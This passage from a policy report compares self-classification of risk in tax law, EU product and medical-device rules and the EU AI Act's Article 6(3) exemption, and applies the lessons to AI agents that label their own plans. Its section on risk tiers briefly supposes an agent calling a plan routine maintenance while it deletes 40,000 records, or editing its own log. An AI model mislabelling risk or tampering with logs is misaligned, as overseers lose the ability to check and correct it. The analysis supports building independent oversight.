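Parts of the tax system involve self-classification. Low-paid American workers decide for themselves whether they are eligible for the earned income credit. In 1994 people claimed $4.4 billion too much, 25.8% of the total. GAO's *Earned Income Credit* attributed the high rate largely to this self-determined eligibility. Taxpayers also report their own filing status, even though marriages are recorded elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC)* describes married couples who filed as unmarried to get a larger credit.

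The closest parallel to a risk tier is the classification of a worker as an employee or an independent contractor. An American business that treats a worker as an employee must withhold income tax, report the wages and pay its own share of Social Security and Medicare taxes. That share is 7.65% of most wages, or $3,825 on a salary of $50,000. If the business classifies the same person as a contractor, it doesn't owe that share. The business makes the choice itself, and the test requires some judgement. It depends mainly on whether the business has the right to control how the person works as well as the result, and no single fact decides it.

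The label also affects how much the IRS can see afterwards. An employee's wages fall in the group with 1% misreporting. A contractor's pay usually counts as sole proprietor income, which the IRS puts in the 55% group, even though many clients report what they pay. Wrongly labeling an employee as a contractor therefore lowers the tax the business owes and makes the worker's own return harder to check.

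Evidence on how often businesses misclassify workers is old. The last comprehensive IRS estimate, for tax year 1984, was that 15% of employers had misclassified 3.4 million workers as contractors. A 2000 study by the consultancy Planmatics for the US Department of Labor found misclassified workers at between 10% and 30% of the firms audited by nine states. States choose some firms for audit because they look suspicious, so that range may be too high for employers in general. Both figures predate the growth of app-based work.

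A 1978 law also weakens the penalty. It lets a business escape past employment taxes for misclassified workers if it had a reasonable basis for treating them as contractors, treated similar workers the same way and filed the required reports. This protects firms that made an honest mistake about an unclear rule, but it also means that a firm with a plausible argument has less to lose by choosing the cheaper label. However, the worker knows the facts as well as the business does, and often has a reason to object, because contractors pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare taxes. A worker who disagrees with the label can ask the IRS to rule on it.

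### What carries over to risk tiers

The Danish and American results suggest that a reviewer gains more from a second source of facts than from trusting or threatening the first. For an AI agent, the second source could be a log kept by the database or payment system the agent uses. The log might show that a plan described as routine maintenance included a request to delete 40,000 customer records.

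The second source has to be independent. Kleven and colleagues assume that employers don't collude with their workers, but note that collusion may be possible in small firms and businesses that work off the books. A log that the agent can edit, or a summary that it writes, gives no more protection than a pay slip the worker filled in.

Even a perfect log records only what an agent did or asked to do, but an action's risk depends on more than that. A command to delete 40,000 records is the same whether the records are duplicates or the only copy. A tax authority that knows a person's wages can calculate the tax, but a reviewer who knows the command still has to judge how dangerous it is.

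Tax returns are also easier to audit than risk labels, because an auditor can often establish the true figure years later from bank statements and invoices. No equivalent records show whether a risk label was right. Suppose an agent marks a plan low-risk although it has a 2% chance of wiping out a database. In 49 cases out of 50 nothing happens, and the label looks correct in hindsight. A reasonable label can also look wrong, if a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of failure does fail. Auditors therefore have to judge each label on what was knowable when the agent chose it, and they may disagree, as the IRS's two teams did.

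Late correction also helps less with risk labels than with taxes. The IRS expects to recover $90 billion of the unpaid tax for 2022, and it can add interest and penalties to compensate for the delay. An audit that finds a mislabelled plan after the plan has run can improve the next label, but it may not recover lost records.

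## Declaring your own conformity: CE marking

Manufacturers put the letters CE on toys, lamps, medical devices and many other goods to declare that they meet European Union requirements. For many of these goods, nobody outside the company checks the declaration before sale, and national authorities test some of them afterwards. European product law depends on the fact that these goods, unlike an agent's plan, are still there to test after the manufacturer has vouched for them.

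CE marking is mainly self-certification. For some products, the manufacturer also works out the risk class, which determines whether an outside assessor has to review the product.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) is the common template for EU laws on particular products. A company that makes LED tubes to replace fluorescent ones, for example, first finds out which laws cover the tube. These laws set "essential requirements", which describe the result a product must achieve, such as protecting users from electric shock, and usually leave the method to the manufacturer.

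Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a product conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's official journal, authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The company can choose another design, but it must then explain how that design meets the essential requirements.

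The explanation goes into a technical file, along with drawings, design calculations, test reports and an analysis of the product's risks. The company then draws up a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the product's compliance, and puts the CE mark on each tube. The company doesn't have to send the file to anyone, but it must keep the file and the declaration for ten years in case a national authority asks for them.

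Importers and distributors act as a partial check. An importer must make sure the manufacturer completed the right procedure and wrote the file, and a distributor must look for the mark and accompanying documents. Neither routinely has to test the product.

Once the tube is on sale, national authorities can buy and test it, which is known as market surveillance. If it fails, they can order the company to fix it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from customers. They can do the same with a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. When one country restricts a product and neither the Commission nor another country objects, the other countries must restrict it too.

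### How much outside checking the law demands

The 2008 decision offers legislators a set of assessment procedures, or modules, of increasing strictness. In Module A, "internal production control", the manufacturer writes the file, controls production and declares conformity "on his sole responsibility", with no outside body involved. A European Commission explainer describes this as an option for products of low risk and complexity, and notes that the manufacturer carries out all the checks an outside body would have done. The decision's stated reason for leaving the work to manufacturers is that they know the design and production process in detail.

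Module A1 adds one or more tests on every product. Module A2 adds checks, at random intervals, on samples that the inspecting body takes from the manufacturer's site before sale. Under both modules, the manufacturer can use either an accredited in-house laboratory or a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national government has formally declared competent to assess products. An in-house laboratory must be independent of the company's commercial, design and production departments.

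Under Module B, a notified body must examine the product's design, usually with a specimen, and it issues a certificate if the design meets the requirements. The manufacturer picks the notified body and might be tempted to look for a lenient one. To discourage this, the decision requires applicants to declare that they have not applied to another body for the same examination, and it requires notified bodies to tell each other about certificates they refuse.

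Legislators decide which modules are available for each type of product, taking into account its risks and the burden on manufacturers. The maker of an LED tube can certify its own product under Module A because the law on low-voltage electrical equipment prescribes that module, not because the company has judged the tube to be safe.

The boundary is less clear for toys. A toy maker may use Module A only if harmonised standards cover all the safety requirements for its toy. Otherwise it needs a notified body. The maker decides whether the standards cover its toy, which can be difficult, as authorities found when they tested climbing frames, swings and activity towers in 2024. According to the European Commission's *Toys (Indoor climbing toys, Swings and Activity towers)*, a climbing arch turned upside down could count as a seesaw, which current toy standards don't recognise.

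### Choosing the class of a medical device

Manufacturers of medical devices have a larger role in setting the tier. *Classification and conformity assessment* (2017), a chapter of the EU's medical device regulation, divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The manufacturer applies the classification rules, which are in an annex, and can usually declare conformity on its own if the result is class I. The main exceptions are sterile devices, devices with a measuring function and reusable surgical instruments, for which a notified body checks only the aspects related to those features. Devices in the three higher classes need a notified body's review, so a device wrongly placed in class I can miss that review.

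If a manufacturer wants class IIa and its notified body thinks the device belongs in IIb, the authority in the manufacturer's home country decides. This process rarely applies to devices that manufacturers place in class I, because they normally have no notified body. A national government can ask the Commission to rule on a device's class, but someone has to suspect a mistake first. Authorities can search an EU database in which the regulation requires manufacturers to register their devices and the class of each. The FDA has no such list of the food ingredients that companies have declared safe without telling it.

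The manufacturer also influences the class by defining the device's intended purpose on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. For example, an app that reads a user's pulse through a phone camera is not a medical device if the company markets it for general fitness. If the company says that doctors can use the readings to choose a treatment, the same code becomes a medical device and needs a notified body. The fitness claim may be honest, but some users may still rely on the app for medical decisions.

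### Why much software moved to a higher class

Under the directive that the 2017 regulation replaced, much medical software fell into class I. The regulation added Rule 11, which puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Such software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also at least class IIa. All other software stays in class I, such as, in an example from European Commission guidance, an app that predicts fertile days to help a user conceive. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, says Rule 11 could further undermine Europe's capacity for innovation.

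As a result, most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions, has moved out of the lowest class, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). Manufacturers still classify their own software, but the rule requires at least class IIa for anything that informs medical decisions.

The Commission now thinks the rule went too far for some products. In December 2025 it proposed lower classes for certain devices, including some software, as part of a wider reform. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays in patients' access to devices among the problems behind the reform. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said one aim was to avoid raising the class of software that has limited impact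 on patients, which this report would call over-classification.

Commentators disagree about how much would change. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules on EU medical and in vitro* predicts less involvement by notified bodies in some cases, while the Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* predicts that almost all medical software will remain in class IIa or above. The proposed wording, which the manufacturer is the first to interpret, may be part of the reason. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, a position paper from a trade association of device makers, argues that the key terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

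The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, has the opposing interest, since its members earn fees from independent checks. It warns that the reform would mean fewer of these checks and new risks for patients. The European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported, and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The reform is not yet law, so the stricter rule still applies.

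### How often products fail the checks

The EU funds joint campaigns in which national authorities collect products and send them to laboratories. In the 2024 campaign, 65 authorities from 28 countries tested 407 products of 16 types, and 268 of them (66%) failed at least one requirement, according to the European Commission's *JACOP 2024 Final*. The sample was not random, because each authority chose its own products, generally by risk, and the report warns that the results do not represent the European market.

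The overall figure also mixes products that manufacturers certify themselves with products that need outside approval. The table separates some of the larger and clearer groups. The results for two of them, radio-controlled toys and gas appliances, come from the 2025 campaign and appear in the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) and *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026).

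| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Tested | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing frames, swings and activity towers | Manufacturer, if standards cover the toy | 89 | 77 (87%) |
| Radio-controlled toys | Manufacturer, if standards cover the toy | 88 | 71 (81%) |
| LED replacement tubes | Manufacturer | 58 | 50 (86%) |
| Electric motors | Manufacturer | 17 | 15 (88%) |
| Air conditioners | Manufacturer | 14 | 3 (21%) |
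| Refrigerators | Manufacturer | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| Gas appliances | Notified body | 74 | 54 (73%) |
| Detonators and boosters | Notified body | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Shop and jewellers' scales sold online | Notified body | 16 | 15 (94%) |

A failure does not always mean a product is dangerous. All 17 electric motors were as efficient as the law requires, but 15 lacked some of the required product information. Missing documents or markings accounted for 23 of the 54 failures among gas appliances. But 74 of the 89 toy climbing frames, swings and towers failed physical tests, for hazards such as openings that could trap a child's head. Authorities rated the risk as high or serious for 50 of the 77 toys that failed any check.

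Products that need a notified body did not clearly do better than those that manufacturers certify themselves. The comparison is weak, because authorities used different tests for each group and looked for suspicious products in every group. Sellers of uncertified scales online have also skipped the notified body, so these failures may have nothing to do with the body's judgement.

The overall failure rate also depended on where the authorities bought the toys. They bought 62 of the 89 climbing frames, swings and towers online, and 92% of those failed the laboratory tests, compared with 63% of the 27 they bought in shops. If they had bought only a third online and each group had failed at the same rate, the overall rate would have been about 73% instead of 83%. A similar campaign in 2020, which covered a slightly different range of toys, found a failure rate of 43%. Toys may have become less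 safe since then, but the difference could come from what the authorities chose to test.

British figures have the same limitation. *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme*, a report by the product safety regulator OPSS, counts 464 failures among 571 products that local authorities had tested in 2024–25, or 81%. The rate has stayed between 76% and 86% since 2020. The regulator notes that local authorities choose products by risk, which is likely to have affected the rates. As with tax audits, a high failure rate among suspicious cases is weak evidence about the rest.

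These campaigns show that many manufacturers, importers or sellers let products onto the market that would have failed a laboratory test, but they provide much less evidence about classification. For dental implants, for example, the laboratories checked chemical properties, sterility and labelling, and nobody set out to check whether manufacturers had chosen the right class. A high failure rate is evidence about self-certification, but a well-made device in the wrong class could pass every test.

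### A fraud that a notified body missed

A well-known failure in European device regulation involved a company that had an outside assessor. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which the EU had placed in the highest risk class. The German company TÜV Rheinland, acting as notified body, certified PIP's quality management system and design dossier, as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* describes. PIP then filled implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of medical gel. By the time PIP implants came off the market in 2010, more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received them, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

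TÜV Rheinland, the notified body, had assessed documents and procedures that did not match what PIP was putting into the implants. It maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court rejected this in 2013 and ordered it to pay damages, but an appeals court cleared it two years later, according to *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015).

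In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply (analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2017). The court left liability to national law, and national courts went on to disagree.

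In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay damages to more than 13,000 women. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges said the company should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. However, TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) counts more than 240 German court decisions dismissing claims against the company, and maintains that a notified body could not have detected the fraud.

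Under the French court's argument, a notified body must compare the manufacturer's output with its purchases, much as a tax authority compares a return with an employer's figures, but it need not cut open implants. PIP could write anything in its design dossier, but it could not have made so many implants from so little approved gel.

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017) now requires both kinds of check that the Court of Justice had found notified bodies had no general duty to make. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. For class III devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials match the quantities of finished products. Most manufacturers of class I devices face neither, because they have no notified body.

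## Exempting your own system: Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 1, 2024, adopts much of the CE marking process. A company whose AI system counts as high-risk has to meet essential requirements, write a technical file, declare conformity and add the CE mark. As with medical devices, the risk tier determines how much of this applies, and the company has a large say in the tier. But while a device maker applies a set of rules to arrive at a class, the AI Act starts with a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and allows a company to conclude that its own tool is an exception.

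The Act calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

### The list and the four ways off it

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry includes systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates".

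The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III. Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can use the exemption if its system meets any one of four conditions. The table's examples come from the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles.

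| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Turning free text into structured data, or spotting duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Polishing the wording of a document that somebody has drafted |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review | Flagging marks that don't fit a teacher's usual grading pattern |
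| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment on the list | Indexing or translating files that somebody will later assess |

The wording leaves some doubt about whether meeting a condition is enough, or whether the provider must also show that the system poses no significant risk. The provisional agreement on the Act, in the unofficial copy on Algolia's *Article 6* page, was more explicit: the absence of significant risk "shall be the case" when a system met one or more of the criteria. The final text is close to this, so a provider has a good argument that meeting one condition is enough. It would still be wise to check the risk separately, because an authority will probably look at the exemption only after something has gone wrong.

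The exemption has one absolute limit. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, however small the provider thinks the risk is. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour.

### One CV tool with two labels

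Suppose a small company sells a tool that reads CVs in any layout and copies each applicant's qualifications, employers and dates into the same columns of a table. A recruiter then reads every row. The tool is on the Act's high-risk list because the company intends it for recruitment, but the company can reasonably call its function a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields, in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task. The tool copies applicants' details without evaluating them, so the bar on exempting systems that profile people doesn't apply.

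The label is defensible, but the tool can still do harm. If it often fails to recognise foreign qualifications and leaves the column blank, some qualified applicants will look unqualified to a recruiter who reads only the table. A careful provider would test for this before writing that the tool poses no significant risk.

In the next release, the company adds a "match score" from 0 to 100 and sorts the applicants by it. The tool now uses personal data to predict how well somebody would do a job, which is profiling, so the system is high-risk. This is true even if the recruiter still makes every decision and the score is merely preparatory, because the bar on profiling overrides all four conditions. For businesses that have already exempted a ranking or filtering tool because a person decides afterwards, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software company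 Secure Privacy, recommends checking the exemption against the Commission's draft guidelines.

Some cases between these two are harder, and honest providers could reach different answers. Suppose that, instead of a score, the company adds a switch that hides every applicant who doesn't list a forklift licence. The provider could call this a narrow procedural task, since the tool only checks for a word. A critic could reply that Annex III explicitly mentions filtering, and that no person ever sees the hidden applicants, so the tool has decided the outcome for them. Whether the tool also profiles applicants depends on whether checking for a licence counts as evaluating a person.

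The provider's choice also affects job applicants. If the tool is high-risk, the employer has to tell applicants that it is using the system, and a rejected applicant may have a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The AI Act gives applicants neither protection if the tool is exempt, although data protection law may still help. An applicant harmed by under-classification may therefore never learn that there was a classification to challenge.

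An employer can also change the tier by connecting the exempt table to its own ranking formula. This changes the tool's purpose and can make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. The original company would normally have to give the employer documentation and technical access to help it comply. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the original company does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system.

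### The high tier is mostly self-certified

A provider that accepts the high-risk label for its scoring tool must manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the tool suitably accurate and secure. For a hiring tool, no outside body checks any of this before sale. The provider itself confirms that its quality management system complies, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that its design process and later monitoring match the documentation. The Act calls this procedure "internal control" and uses it for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, unless a system is part of a regulated product with its own procedure.

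The exception is biometrics, such as systems that identify faces at a distance. Here the provider may use internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise a notified body must assess the system. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other areas after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

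A hiring-tool company therefore decides for itself both whether its tool is high-risk and whether it meets the high-risk requirements. Exempting the tool saves the company the cost of the compliance work and leaves no records of that work for an authority to inspect later. It doesn't avoid an outside examination, as a false class I label might for a medical device. A provider that would do the compliance work badly gains less from a false exemption than one that would do it properly.

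### What the provider writes down, and who reads it

Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before it markets the system and to give that document to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) requires the provider to register itself and the exempted system in an EU database. For the CV table, the entry would include the company's contact details, the tool's name and purpose, and the condition the company relies on, which is the narrow procedural task.

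Registration gives the authorities a list of the exempted systems, from which they can draw a random sample. An authority could pick 100, request their assessments under Article 6(4), which does not require prior suspicion, and estimate how many are wrong. It would also have to test some of the systems, because the providers write the assessments. These articles do not require authorities to sample.

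The list has a large gap, however, because it covers only providers that accept that their system is in Annex III and then claim an exemption. A company that thinks its product was never in Annex III does not register it. Whether a system is in Annex III depends on what the provider intends it for, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could sell the same scoring software as a general tool for ranking documents and never mention job applicants, much as the maker of a pulse-reading app can call it a fitness product. The database would then contain no entry to sample. If the company's own sales material shows the software ranking CVs, though, the claim will be hard to defend.

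Exempted biometric, law enforcement and migration systems appear only in a non-public part of the database when they are used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control. The Commission and certain national authorities can see these entries, but the entries don't have to include the condition the provider relied on. So where an error could deprive someone of their liberty, the register contains the least information about why the provider thought its system was harmless.

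### What happens if the provider is wrong

National market surveillance authorities, the same kind of bodies that test toys and lamps, enforce the limits of the exemption. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline, and the provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. A provider that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. If the system is in use in other countries, the authority also informs them and the Commission.

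Article 80 prescribes an immediate fine only if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider whose mistake is plausible gets time to correct it. Its penalty in the earlier formula is close to zero, so if it is caught with a false low label, it has to do little more than the compliance work it was trying to avoid. Intent is also hard to prove, as American tax auditors have found, and a written assessment that cites one of the four conditions is a respectable defence.

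This argument has two limits. Withdrawing or rebuilding a product that customers already use is expensive, whatever the fine. The Act's general penalty rules also allow fines for breaches of a high-risk provider's duties, and both negligence and intent can affect the amount. An authority might argue that a careless provider had been in breach all along, but the courts would have to decide whether that is compatible with the gentler procedure in Article 80.

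The maximum fine for breaching a high-risk provider's duties depends on the size of the company. Article 99 sets it at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A group with a turnover of €2 billion therefore risks up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000. Since the 2026 amendments, the lower figure also applies to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business definition. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This matters because the authority will usually begin by asking for the provider's own assessment.

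Article 99 doesn't list the duties to document and register an exemption among the breaches with a €15 million maximum, so penalties for ignoring them depend mainly on national law. However, a 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. It also allowed the office to apply the €15 million or 3% maximum to a breach of any applicable provision. A large model developer that sells its own hiring assistant and fails to register an exemption therefore faces that maximum, while a start-up that builds a similar assistant on another company's model faces whatever penalty its national law provides.

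### How the decision came to rest with the provider

The Commission's original draft of April 2021 contained no exemption, so every system on the Annex III list was high-risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which both had to approve the law, thought this too broad, and each proposed a different way of narrowing it.

The Council, which represents the member states, adopted a position on December 6, 2022 that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to lead to a significant risk. Parliament's position of June 14, 2023 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the national authority and give its reasons, and the authority would have had three months to object. A provider that misclassified its system and marketed it before the three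 months ended could have been fined.

Parliament's version would still have let the provider propose the label, but an authority would have received every low label before the product went on sale. Checking them would have taken a lot of staff time. If 1,000 providers in one country each sent a notification, and each took a day to check, one official would need between four and five years to get through them, and most would probably have been correct.

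Negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023, and the Act was signed the following June, according to European Sources Online. The Act kept the provider's right to decide, but it replaced the general judgement about risk with four conditions and the advance letter to the authority with a database entry. The provider doesn't have to wait for the authority, which now has to act if it disagrees.

In September 2023, while talks were still going on, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, called the exemption a loophole and asked lawmakers to return to the Commission's original list. They argued that the exemption would create legal uncertainty, that countries would apply it differently, that authorities lacked the resources to enforce it, and that it would reward unscrupulous companies at the expense of responsible ones. The following month, Parliament's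 legal service also criticised the planned conditions, partly on grounds of legal certainty, according to the news site Euractiv.

The main reply is that Annex III is too broad without an exemption. It lists areas of use, so it would cover a program that corrects the spelling in a teacher's reports as well as one that grades the pupils. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 18% of 106 business systems as high-risk and 42% as not, and could not classify the other 40%. If the true share was close to 58%, the original list would have classified many systems as high-risk unnecessarily.

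Supporters can also point to the safeguards in the final text: the bar on exempting systems that profile people, the register, the fines for deliberate misclassification, and the Commission's power to revise the four conditions. The Commission may add or change a condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that a listed kind of system is harmless. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to protect people.

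These safeguards address the worry about abuse better than the worry about uncertainty. The bar on profiling stops providers from exempting many of the most dangerous hiring, credit and policing tools, but it doesn't help with the forklift filter. The Commission's power to delete a condition depends on the evidence it receives, much of which would have to come from the register and from complaints.

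The appliedAI figures come closest to measuring how hard it is to classify systems, but appliedAI's own experts did the classifying, using a draft of the law without the present exemption. The study therefore shows how unclear the list was to people who had studied it, but not whether two companies with similar products would choose the same label. Nobody can measure that from the register until providers have to use it, which for most of them is still a year away.

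### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes meant to simplify the AI Act, one of which would have abolished the requirement to register exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but neither the public nor an authority would have had a list of the exempted systems. The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion of January 2026, warning that the change would reduce accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption when they should not.

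Parliament and the Council kept the register but shortened its entries. The amending regulation, dated July 8, 2026 and in force since July 27, deleted two of the nine items that a provider had to supply about an exempted system. The deleted items were a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk (item 7) and the list of member states where the system was on the market or in use (item 9). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the changes.

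Item 6, the condition or conditions the provider relies on, remains. The public database will therefore show that the CV company relies on the narrow procedural task condition, but not why it thinks copying CVs into a table is such a task. The provider keeps its full reasoning in its own files and has to show it only to a national authority that asks. Journalists, competitors or rejected applicants who doubt the label can complain to an authority, but they will have to work out for themselves what the provider might have got wrong.

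The regulation's recitals describe registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and present the shorter form as a way to cut costs while keeping the same level of protection. The saving looks small, because a provider must still write a full assessment and the deleted item required only a short summary of it. Removing the list of countries may also make checks harder, since an authority in Belgium, for example, can no longer tell from an entry whether a tool is on sale there. Article 49 still refers to item 9 in its rules on the closed part of the database, although that item no longer exists, which seems to be an oversight.

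The same regulation postponed the rules for Annex III systems, including Article 6(3) itself, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2, 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delay covers only the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of the companies involved. It does not cover the articles on registration and reclassification, but those have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

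The date also matters because the Act largely exempts older systems. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. The maker of the CV scoring tool can therefore postpone the question of whether its tool is high-risk by releasing it before the 2027 date and not significantly changing its design. This may not last long for software that changes often, but it is a legal way to avoid the high tier's requirements without making any claim about risk.

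### Late guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, by February 2, 2026. The Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on May 19, more than three months late. At the end of July, Secure Privacy still described them as a draft but was already advising companies to treat them as the reference text. The guidelines matter even to providers who disagree with them, because Article 80 requires authorities to use the Commission's guidelines when they re-examine a provider's classification.

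The draft guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the main terms and give examples for every area of Annex III. The Commission notes that the examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they leave less room for honest mistakes and make it harder for a provider to defend a label that contradicts a published example.

A company could try to game the conditions by cutting a product into small pieces. It could divide a hiring system into one program that copies CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that writes to the candidates, and then describe each as a narrow or preparatory task. According to Freshfields, the draft allows a component to stay outside the high-risk tier only if it is genuinely separable, performs strictly procedural or preparatory functions and does not contribute to the high-risk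 purpose. If the copying program exists only to feed the program that ranks people, the provider can't exempt it by selling it as a separate module. The same approach extends to agentic systems, in which AI agents coordinate through a series of connected actions.

### When the Commission decides instead

The AI Act also contains a procedure in which the provider argues for the lower tier and someone else decides. It applies to general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Some of these count as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

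Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the higher tier. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or act on an alert from a panel of scientists. A provider that wants the Commission to reconsider a designation must give new reasons and wait at least six months.

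The CV company and the model developer can both argue that their product is an exception. The CV company's tool is exempt unless an authority finds a reason to investigate and proves the company wrong, but the developer's product stays in the higher tier unless its arguments convince the Commission. The developer's classification also starts from a number, the amount of computing used. The developer measures this itself, but the Commission can compare the figure with what it knows about the developer's hardware. There is no comparable number for whether software materially influences a hiring decision.

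The Commission can do this because few companies train models of that size. National authorities could not easily run the same procedure for every recruitment, education and credit tool in Europe. They could run it for a narrower group, such as exempted tools that reject people before a human reviews their case, but the Act does not provide for this.

### Canada and South Korea

In Canada's federal government, a formula makes the final classification instead of the party under review. The government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, not private companies. Before a department launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The form turns the answers into a percentage. A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I, up to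 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III and anything higher in Level IV.

If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk, the form deducts 15% from its impact score. A score of 54% then falls below 50%, which moves the system from Level III, where a person has to make the final decision, to Level II, where the system may decide alone.

This is mostly self-reporting, since the department supplies the facts and the form calculates the tier from them. A department that wants a lower tier has to answer specific questions falsely or generously, and those answers are easier to check than a general conclusion that a system poses no significant risk. Departments must publish their completed assessments, so outsiders can read the answers. But a department that knows the scoring can see which answers would put its system below a threshold.

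South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, requires a company to check in advance whether its own AI is "high-impact", a category that includes uses in health care, hiring and lending. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. The EU's national authorities may give advice on the AI Act, especially to small companies, but Article 6 contains no procedure for requesting a ruling before a product goes on sale.

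A right to ask the ministry would help the provider of the forklift filter, which is unsure of its classification and wants an answer before it signs contracts. It would do much less to prevent deliberate under-classification. Because asking is voluntary, a company that prefers the lower tier and has a plausible argument for it is better off not asking, so the ministry will hear mainly from companies already inclined to be careful. If the ministry publishes its answers, however, a competitor with a similar product will find it harder to claim ignorance.

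## Estimating your own risk: bank capital and aircraft hazards

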